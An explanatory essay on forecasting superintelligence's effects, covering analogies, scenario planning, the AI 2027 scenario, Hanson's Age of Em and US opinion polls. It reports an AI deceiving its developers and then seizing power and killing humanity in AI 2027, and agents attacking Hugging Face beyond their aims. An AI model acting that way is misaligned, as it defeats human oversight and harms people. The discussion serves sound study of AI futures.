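In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people usually think of one analogy that supports their view and then stop looking. They mention an American agency that approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

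They also retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school course in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member about similar teams he had known. The man said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

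Green and Armstrong turned this kind of question into a method:

1. An organiser writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The organiser recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert writes down as many analogies as possible.
4. For each analogy, the expert lists similarities and differences, rates the overall similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that is closest to what happened.
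5. The organiser takes the outcome of the expert's highest-rated analogy as that expert's forecast.

They tested it on eight real conflicts, disguised so that experts would not recognise them. These included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam.

| Who made the forecast | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Somebody choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
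| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Those who thought of only one analogy | 38% |
| Those who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Those who thought of two or more and knew the closest one at first hand | 60% |

Experts who used structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and those using analogies 57%. Neither long experience of managing conflicts nor discussing the case with colleagues helped. In 22 cases, the experts' own forecasts contradicted the outcomes of their analogies. Only 25% of those forecasts were correct, while the organiser's rule would have got 45% right.

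The 60% figure comes from just 23 forecasts. Experts who can think of several analogies may also know more about the subject, so asking other people for a second analogy might not help them as much.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami later asked MBA students to forecast how many of its aims a space mission would achieve, with the mission's identity disguised (*Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*). Unaided, 22.6% chose the right answer from five options. Using a simpler version of structured analogies, 27.3% did. These percentages match 12 correct answers from 53 students and then 12 from 44, so the improvement may be due only to some students missing the later session. Small groups that pooled their analogies over dinner were right 57% of the time, but there were only about eight groups, and they had already seen the question.

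Analogies suit some questions about superintelligence better than others. There is no known case of a machine outthinking everybody, so no expert could draw an analogy from firsthand experience to predict what a superintelligence would be able to do. Questions about how people would use it have many precedents. For example, someone wondering whether a government would share the profits with its citizens could compare what Norway, Alaska and Nigeria did with their oil money.

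### Metaphors in policy

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge) or what side effects it has (a pollutant). His review also lists what each analogy draws officials' attention to. For example, officials who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to think about rivalry between states, while those who compare it with electricity tend to think about its use across industries and who gains from it.

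The choice of analogy can decide a court case. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. If a judge agreed, the companies would look like copyists. Others compared a generator to an art inspector who measures paintings and keeps no copies, which would make training look legal. American law also protects websites from being sued over what their users post. A chatbot's maker might share some of that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but might be liable for what it writes if it is like an author.

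Maas thinks every metaphor hides something, and that policymakers should ask what a metaphor leaves out and which others they could have used. He does not try to find the correct one, and he says little about how well any of the 55 metaphors fits.

### Does the wording change what people think?

Many writers believe that descriptions of AI influence how the public sees it. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), for example, says that metaphors affect whether people trust AI too much or fear it unnecessarily. A common complaint is that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make programs sound like people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change people's views of AI.

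Between January and May 2026, researchers gave Americans packets of seven or eight pages, made from news articles, press releases and reports. Some packets were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others were about recommendation systems, which suggest films or things to buy. For each subject, the researchers wrote one version that described the systems in human terms and one that didn't. The first said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a reading test, 815 of the 900 responses remained.

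Before and after reading, the participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers such as doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 for an effect means the results are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't.

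The human-like wording made almost no difference. When the researchers combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The Doomsday packet, in contrast, made people think worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and reduced their confidence in safety testing (about 37). It did not change their views on whether AI would replace workers.

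So what a text said about AI mattered much more than whether it used human-like words. But people read the packets only once, while someone who hears for years that a chatbot "wants to help" might gradually come to believe it. The participants were also not typical of Americans in age or education. And the experiment tested human-like words, such as saying that a model "thinks", rather than analogies, such as saying that superintelligence will treat us as we treat gorillas.

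In a 2011 experiment, researchers did change the analogy. According to LawAI, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on policies like those in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law enforcement, so the comparison affected their opinions but didn't determine them.

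### Testing "AI is like electricity"

Anyone can check an analogy for superintelligence in a few minutes with pen and paper:

1. Write down the question, and at least two other analogies that might answer it.
2. For each, write down the mechanism, meaning what caused what in the familiar case.
3. Look for the difference that would break the mechanism.
4. Decide what you would expect to see if the analogy were wrong.

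Suppose Ann wants to know how soon superintelligence would change her job and her housework. She has heard that AI is like electricity. She also thinks of mobile phones, which spread much faster than forecasters expected, and of a company that hires a thousand clever employees.

Then she writes down the mechanisms. The big gains from electric motors took decades because owners first had to rebuild their factories. Phones spread quickly because each buyer could use one without rebuilding anything. New employees can start work in the existing offices, and some of them can work out how to improve the company. In the home, electric appliances made chores easier, but families began to wash clothes more often and expect cleaner rooms. The sociologist Joann Vanek found that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

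The most important difference is that electricity can't plan, whereas a superintelligence might reorganise a company itself, as the clever employees could. A vacuum cleaner needs somebody to push it, but a capable robot could do the whole job while Ann was out. If so, the reasons for the long delay at work and the long hours at home would disappear. Some delays would remain, because laws, customers and Ann's habits would still take time to change.

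Ann can now say what would count against the comparison. Electricity would be a poor guide to work if companies became far more productive within two or three years of buying AI agents, without reorganising anything. It would be a poor guide to the home if families with household robots spent half as long on chores as similar families without them. So far, Furman's estimates show no clear rise in productivity, which is what someone relying on the analogy would expect. But today's AI still needs people to do much of the reorganising, so this is weak evidence about a machine that wouldn't need them to.

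Electricity is an even less useful analogy for judging safety because AI systems, unlike electricity, can pursue aims that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Electricity kills people through shocks and fires, and engineers made it safer by studying accidents and changing the wiring rules.

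## What can scenarios do, and how do they mislead?

A scenario tells a story about something that might happen, while an analogy starts from a past event. Companies and governments usually write several scenarios at once to prepare for more than one future, and some of the most widely read work on superintelligence is now written as scenarios. Scenarios can make people take seriously a future they would otherwise have ignored, but they can also make that future seem much more likely than it is.

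### Shell and the oil crisis

Herman Kahn, who co-wrote the 1967 forecasts for the year 2000, also wrote scenarios about nuclear war for American military planners. Around 1970 the oil company Shell borrowed the idea. Pierre Wack, who worked for Shell in France, ran an early trial and explains in *Scenarios* (1985) why it disappointed him.

His team picked two uncertain things: whether France would have a lot of natural gas, and whether its government would loosen the rules that favoured French oil companies. They combined two possibilities for each into four stories. The stories were consistent, but they only combined uncertainties that everyone already knew about, and each pointed to a different obvious strategy. Shell's top managers could not use a later, broader set either.

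Wack then began to separate what was uncertain from what had already happened but not yet had its effects. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, trouble can be expected at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later. His team looked for the same kind of certainty in the oil market by studying the exporting countries one at a time. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more from it than its government could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to run down, so it would do better to raise the price than to pump more. Since demand for imports was growing fast, Wack's team concluded that a large price rise was almost certain and that only its date and size were uncertain.

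In September 1972, Shell's planning team showed managers some stories in which oil ran short around 1975 and others in which it didn't. One of the stories without a shortage depended on what the team called three miracles. First, Shell would have to find enough new oil in every region at once, though its own explorers put the chance at 30% for each. If the regions were independent, the chance of succeeding in just three would be 0.3³, or under 3%. Second, exporters would have to sell as much oil as their customers wanted. Third, there could be no wars or accidents, because nobody would have oil to spare. Managers who believed in steady growth could now see what they had been assuming.

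The oil crisis came in the autumn of 1973, sooner than in Shell's scenarios. But in the months after the presentation, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had acted on it. Wack decided that a good document was not enough and that his job was to change how managers pictured the world. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise describes Shell's scenarios as never really about predicting the future.

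### One household, four futures

Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell, taught a version of the method in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. His version became so popular that, according to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), most practitioners don't know it is only one of more than two dozen techniques. Mind Tools summarises it in eight steps, which a family can follow too. Suppose Nora, a bookkeeper, and Paul, a nurse, live with their small son in a town of 90,000 people.

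1. They choose a question that they have to decide: should they buy a bigger house with a 25-year mortgage?
2. They list what the answer depends on, such as their two salaries, the price of houses and the future of the hospital.
3. They list the wider forces behind those things, such as what AI can do, who owns it, how governments tax it and how fast the town is ageing.
4. They rank the forces by how important and how uncertain they are. Ageing is important but fairly predictable, because nearly everyone who will be over 70 there in 2046 is already over 50. It therefore belongs in every story.
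5. They take the two forces that are both very important and very uncertain, and make each one an axis.
6. They write a story for each of the four combinations.
7. They ask how the decision would turn out in each story.
8. They choose signs that would show which story is coming true.

The four stories differ in whether people keep control and who gets the gains, two of the questions that divide accounts of the future. All are set in 2040 and assume that superintelligence has arrived.

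| | Most people share the gains | A few get the gains |
|---|---|---|
| People can still correct or stop the machines | The Dividend | The Gatehouse |
| They can't | The Landlord | The Margin |

In the Dividend scenario, every resident owns a share of what the machines earn, and the family receives $5,000 a month. Nora works only on Tuesdays, signing the town's accounts because the law still requires a person to do it. She rarely finds a mistake. Paul works two shifts a week at the hospital, where machines diagnose, operate on and lift patients, and he mostly sits with those who are frightened. On Thursday evening they go to a meeting where the council votes against letting an AI redraw the bus routes. On Saturday they again fail to win a table at the restaurant by the river, which holds a draw because everyone in town can now afford to eat there.

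In the Gatehouse scenario, a few hundred shareholders and officials control the machines. Nora's firm closed in 2033. She now checks receipts for an AI company that pays by the receipt, and in a good week she earns a third of her old wage. Paul works on the hospital ward for patients without a subscription, while subscribers upstairs get treatments he has only read about. Tutoring is free, so their son spends Wednesday learning physics from a better teacher than either parent had, though the job he is preparing for may not exist. On Friday Paul signs a petition about the hospital. The mayor is sympathetic, but the town depends on two companies for most of its taxes.

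In the Landlord, machines run almost everything, and they do it generously. Companies and councils handed over one decision after another, though nobody decided that machines should be in charge. Groceries arrive on Monday before anyone has ordered them. Nora sings in two choirs. The hospital stopped using human nurses because patients did better without them, so Paul visits some of his old patients as a friend. His back no longer hurts, thanks to a treatment he doesn't understand. On Wednesday he finds that the footbridge to his mother's street is gone. When he asks why, he gets a courteous answer he can't follow, and there is nobody to complain to. He and Nora are happy most weeks, but they have no idea whether it will last.

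In the Margin, nobody controls the machines, and they have little use for the town. Data centres outbid households for electricity, so the power comes on at ten at night and Nora does the washing at midnight. Solar panels cover the nearby farms, and food takes most of the family's money. Paul runs a clinic in a church hall with equipment the hospital left behind. Nora keeps the books for a barter market, on paper, and has more work than she can manage. On Sunday they argue about moving in with her sister, who has heard that the power is better in the north.

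The mortgage looks sensible only in the Dividend. In the Gatehouse the couple would probably lose the house along with Nora's salary, in the Landlord they would be housed well anyway, and in the Margin they would wish they had kept their savings. Schwartz treats a decision that looks good in only one scenario as a big gamble. The couple's signs might include a law that gives residents a share of AI profits, the proportion of taxes that comes from wages, and how often hospital staff successfully overrule an AI system. An event like the attack on Hugging Face would be slight evidence for the scenarios in the bottom row.

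The grid is easy to use but crude. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a workshop guide, warns that it favours extremes and tends to produce caricatures of the present. The grid misses mixed outcomes, such as people keeping control of hospitals but losing it over banks, or some countries gaining while others get nothing. It also has no box for extinction, so a family that used only these four stories would leave out the possibility that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

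### Likely steps and unlikely stories

The four boxes are broad, and one of them has to come true if superintelligence arrives and people survive it. The stories inside them are narrow. For the Gatehouse to happen as written, superintelligence has to arrive by 2040, its makers have to keep control of it, it has to replace bookkeepers, governments have to leave the profits with the owners, and the hospital has to sell its best care by subscription. Suppose each of these has an 80% chance if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is:

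0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible may not notice how unlikely the whole story is. Every detail that Nora and Paul add, such as the physics lessons, lowers the probability a little more.

Added details often make a story feel more likely, even though they can't make it more likely to be true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller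 is also a bank teller.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. To check, the researchers asked another group to rate the chance of each description on a scale, which gave them no reason to read the words that way, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When students chose which description to bet on for $10, 56% made the mistake. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% did.

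Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same break in relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and break together. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, though it should have lowered it.

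The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and people find an outcome easier to believe once they know what might cause it. Students put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 3.1%, but the chance of a flood drowning that many anywhere in North America at 2.2%. A writer who explains how machines could seize power or cure every disease supplies causes in the same way.

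Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without imagining a cause. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking students to explain the result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to expect an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record of wins and losses. A few minutes' imagining therefore changed some expectations but not others. The effect may be stronger in people who have watched films about killer robots for decades.

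Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this mistake less often when they estimate counts instead of percentages. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave the second, narrower group a higher figure. When the question instead asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake, and when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55, only 11% did. Nora and Paul could use the same method by imagining 100 futures and asking in how many of them superintelligence arrives by 2040, then in how many of those its makers keep control, and so on through the story.

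A low probability for one story doesn't make its ending unlikely, because other routes may lead to the same ending. If there were ten independent ways for people to lose control of AI, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one would happen would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that scenarios hide this, because a plan's success makes one neat story but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one account of a disaster therefore shows only that this account is unlikely.

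### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, then threw the draft away and started again. They extended trends in computing power and test scores, ran about 25 exercises in which people played companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

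In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that write code and uses them to speed up its research on better agents. By March 2027 the agents are better than the best human programmers. China steals one of the models. That autumn the company has an AI that does research far better than people, and its staff find signs that the AI is deceiving them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

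The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee is afraid of losing to China and carries on. The AI's successors win everybody's trust, take over more and more of the economy, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and replaces the AI with one whose reasoning people can read. The United States stays ahead, makes a deal with China and grows extremely rich, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in history. The authors wanted this ending to be more hopeful but did not offer it as advice. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes what they think should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, although companies could have built it in 2030.

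The year in the title misled many readers. The team chose 2027 as a plausible date, but Kokotajlo's median for the rapid acceleration in AI research was already 2028 when they published. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces how his median moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to about 2030 by November. FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast and was more cautious from the start, reports that Lifland had moved to early 2032 by January 2026. Newspapers presented the change as a retreat. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, said many others had also pushed their dates back as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were.

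The sharpest criticism concerned the mathematics behind the date. The authors partly relied on a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In one version of their model, every doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs under the name titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes d months, all the doublings together take:

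d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

If the first doubling took five months, AI could do tasks of any length after 50 months, whether it started with one-minute or one-day tasks. The forecast therefore depended much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on how good AI was at the time. The authors accepted some of the criticism and built a new model.

They have also graded the story against events, which few writers of scenarios do. A reader's check in the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found it about a month ahead of reality, though on its easiest predictions. The authors followed with their own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026). Their most recent grading, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), puts progress in the real world at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in the story. The pace converts to a date by division:

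real waiting time = waiting time in the story ÷ pace

If events move at 75% of the story's pace, a change that the story places 21 months after publication would take 28 months. At that pace, the authors expect AI good enough to replace a leading AI company's programmers around the middle of 2027, or early 2028 if the true pace is 60%.

| What the authors wrote about 2026 | How they judged it in summer 2026 |
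|---|---|
| AI automates much of the coding at leading companies | Very close |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About right |
| China merges its AI projects and gives them top priority for chips | No sign of it |
| The leading American company can keep out major criminal hackers | Not yet |
| The public becomes much more concerned about AI | Their biggest error, on the survey they had chosen |

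Progress fell far below the overall figure on how much AI speeds up research, which drives the whole scenario. It was only 17% of what the forecasters had predicted, though part of the shortfall is because they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The blog Second Thoughts objected to an earlier overall estimate of 65% because it rested mainly on test scores and data centre construction.

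Events since the summer fit the story in some ways. AI is now helping to build its successors, as Amodei wrote in September, and *AI 2027* depends on that mechanism. For late 2026, *AI 2027* describes AI taking some jobs and throwing the market for junior programmers into turmoil. Stalled hiring in the United States is consistent with that, but unemployment is still low. Most of the dramatic events in the story come after March 2027, so nobody can check them yet. Accurate predictions about data centres and test scores are weak evidence that the story is right about whether an AI would deceive its makers or what a committee would do about it.

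### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson assumes a single invention, the emulation of a human brain on a computer, and uses standard economics and other social science to predict what a world with it would be like, rather than following events month by month. He calls an emulation an "em".

Hanson argues that an employer with one excellent em can copy it as easily as a file. With unlimited copies of the best workers, competition drives pay down to the cost of running one more. Ems therefore work most of the time and earn barely enough to exist, although they need never be hungry, ill or in pain. Ordinary humans can't compete with ems for jobs. They live far from the em cities, and most are comfortably retired because humans owned everything at the start and their investments pay well. Hanson guesses that the economy doubles every month, which would make it about 4,000 times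 as large after a year.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university as Hanson, listed ten weaknesses on Econlib in 2016. For a reader interested in everyday life, the most serious is that Hanson writes very little about biological humans. Caplan considers them our real descendants and wanted half the book to be about them. He also thinks employers would copy only the most docile workaholics. If so, Hanson's account of ems with recognisably human habits would be mostly wrong.

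Caplan finds the monthly doubling least credible. Hanson supports it partly by pointing to 3D printers, which can print about half their own parts in three days, and partly by assuming that the next economic era will speed up growth as much as farming and industry did. Caplan replies that planning rules alone could hold back such growth, as could shortages of land or minerals.

He also doubts that the human pensioners would be safe. An em that thinks a thousand times faster than a person lives through many generations in one human year. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. Over 100 generations, the chance that one of them does so is:

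1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

So people would face a risk of about 40% in a single year. This calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent of the last. Hanson thinks ems would depend on the same laws and financial system as humans. That would give every generation the same reason to leave humans alone, which would lower the risk. Caplan himself expects docile ems to pose no serious threat.

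The political scientist Henry Farrell, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, thought Hanson assumed that competition quickly finds the most efficient way to organise society. Farrell believed that institutions change haltingly and often for political reasons, so social science can identify the forces that limit the future but can't predict it. He preferred the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which vast hierarchies exploit people, and thought Hanson's book was useful in the way good science fiction is.

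Hanson answered by distinguishing weather from climate. Nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, but scientists can say how a change in the atmosphere will alter the usual range of weather. In the same way, he thinks he can describe the social climate of a world with ems without predicting particular events. He asked why anyone would look at examples of possible futures if people could learn nothing about the range they come from. He suspected that Farrell had taken his single detailed description for a confident forecast, when Hanson meant it as a central guess with a lot of uncertainty around it.

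The distinction is a good one, but climate scientists can test their models against long records of the planet's climate, whereas Hanson has one human history with two great economic changes in it. His central invention also hasn't arrived, and AI has come a long way without copying anyone's brain. But his argument about wages doesn't depend on copying brains. Any worker that employers can copy cheaply, whether an em or an AI agent, would push down pay for the same work, as the models of full automation also predict.

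### Official sets and role-play

Vinge, who had called the future beyond superintelligence opaque, also used scenarios. In a 2007 talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, he supposed that nobody works out how to write the software superintelligence would need, and described three futures that could follow. In one, great powers return to threatening each other with nuclear weapons. In another, a long golden age begins, with a richer and eventually smaller population. In the third, civilisation collapses and recovers again and again. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he wanted people to plan for the possibility that it would not happen.

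Governments tend to stay closer to the present. For the 2023 international AI safety summit, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. They differ in what AI can do, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, AI puts many people out of work, and in another it falls short of expectations. In 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described four paths for AI progress up to 2030, in which it stalls, slows, continues at today's pace or accelerates. These paths describe what AI will be able to do, so somebody would still have to work out what each one means for a family.

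Think tanks publish similar sets. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts its scenarios by whether AI research speeds itself up or progress levels off, and by whether one organisation dominates or several compete. Each of its five main scenarios splits into two endings. The splits show readers that a decision could still change how a scenario ends, but ten endings are a lot to keep in mind. Wack later said that the six scenarios he had shown Shell's managers were far too many.

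People can also act scenarios out. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Cambridge, players take the roles of governments and AI companies and decide each turn what to build and whom to trust. After running 43 games over four years, the organisers reported that players usually raced one another and that good outcomes nearly always needed rivals to cooperate.

There is some evidence that role-playing helps people predict how conflicts end. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who tested structured analogies, also asked people to forecast the outcomes of real conflicts. Those who only imagined themselves in each side's position were right 31 to 33% of the time, against 28% for guessing. When groups took the roles and argued with one another, their decisions matched the real ones about 60% of the time. But the participants in those experiments were playing other humans. Someone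 playing a superintelligence can't make moves cleverer than their own, which is the problem Vinge's editor pointed out.

### When society answers back

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that most AI scenarios give people too small a role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) examines accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He complains that these accounts trace how the technology advances but show society sliding towards disaster almost without a fight. He wants scenarios to branch wherever people could react, and he names several ways they might.

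People act on what they believe is happening. If customers expect a bank to fail, they all withdraw their money, and even a sound bank fails. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might strike or vote for a ban before it takes any. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over rules for AI. Opponents can also organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and people whose income depends on AI companies may organise to defend those companies.

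Some early choices are hard to undo. American railways used more than twenty different track widths before the Civil War, and the North's victory helped make one of them standard. Choices about who may copy AI models could last similarly. Countries will also differ, because the European Union regulates more than the United States, and China's ruling party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Within families, some people will grow attached to machines that care for them, and others will resist them because they feel pushed.

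Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", meaning a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superintelligence. It could happen before superintelligence arrives, or even if it never does. For Nora and Paul, the most disruptive event of the 2030s might be a panic over house prices or a general strike, while AI still makes mistakes with receipts.

This is a fair criticism of stories in which nobody resists. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' point that anyone who holds back alone falls behind. The Luddites did not stop the machines, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also gives no probabilities for his branches. The branches multiply quickly, since five points where society could go either way produce 32 stories, and Wack's managers couldn't cope with six. A practical compromise is to write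 a few stories and mark the points in each where people could have changed the outcome.

Scenarios can change what people do. If *AI 2027* frightened a government into slowing its AI companies, the story would become less accurate because people had believed it. If it convinced a government that it was in a race, it could help start one. A scenario may therefore prove inaccurate because its writers misjudged the world or because people acted on it.

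### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Shell is the usual example of scenarios working, but most of the evidence comes from people who worked on them. According to Wack, Shell sold its excess oil in 1981, before prices fell, while competitors were stocking up after the Iran–Iraq war began. Nobody knows what Shell would have done without the scenarios. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them.

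A few controlled experiments have tested scenarios. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that management students who worked through a full scenario exercise were less easily swayed by how a problem was worded. In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments in which experts judged long-term investments after reading one or more scenarios. Reading several did not make the experts more or less confident overall, although people often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. The experts favoured an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had read and less if it did badly, which fits Carroll's results with students.

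Experts who read several scenarios were also more likely to choose flexible investments, which they could expand or change later. Neither experiment followed people long enough to see whether their choices turned out better, and neither involved families or superintelligence. For Nora and Paul, the flexible choice might be a smaller mortgage they could pay from Paul's salary alone.

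## What does the public expect, and what do the polls measure?

In polls, far more Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it, and most want AI developers to slow down. Few pollsters ask about superintelligence itself, and the answers depend heavily on how they word the question.

In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited.

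### Good for me, bad for the country

People are less gloomy about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, and then about its effect "on you, personally".

| Expected effect over 20 years | On society | On you, personally |
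|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat positive | 16% | 23% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% |
| Very or somewhat negative | 40% | 31% |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% |

An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted between 9 and 13 October, found a similar gap. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad.

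In the same poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, and 34% saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. Many of the people in these two groups are probably different. Among Democrats, 40% saw a high risk of extinction and 29% saw a big chance of easier tasks, while among Republicans 24% saw the risk and 42% saw the benefit. But a person could consistently believe both. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect AI to improve life until it kills everybody.

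The gap also appears in views about jobs. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, voters who thought AI hurt job creation in the United States outnumbered those who thought it helped by 35 points, but the difference was only 5 points for people's daily lives (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). A year earlier, Americans in general expected job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*). By June 2026, half of Americans feared that AI could put somebody in their household out of work (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*). That question covers the whole household, not just the worker, so the result doesn't prove that the gap has closed.

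People know their own lives firsthand but learn about the country mostly from the news, which may explain part of the difference. For decades, Americans have been more likely to say that crime is rising nationally than that it is rising where they live. People can also have good reasons to answer differently about themselves and the country. A retired teacher has no job to lose but may still worry about her grandchildren's jobs.

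The nearest thing to a public forecast of ordinary life, area by area, is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its researchers asked about 1,300 adults what effect AI would have over ten years on 13 areas, some in the spring and some in the summer. Eight of them are:

| Area | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
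| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas where more people expected good than harm. The public therefore agrees with Amodei about where AI will help most but shares little of his optimism about other areas of life.

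Most people also want a human doctor to read their medical scans, even if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 81% wanted both to read the scans, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only the AI. This supports the economists who expect demand for human workers to last, though respondents did not have to pay for the extra doctor.

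### How many people fear extinction?

Polls in 2026 have put the share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity between 17% and 73%. The 73% figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The 17% figure comes from a Politico survey of 2,064 adults earlier that month, which Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted in late May and early June.

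| What people said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
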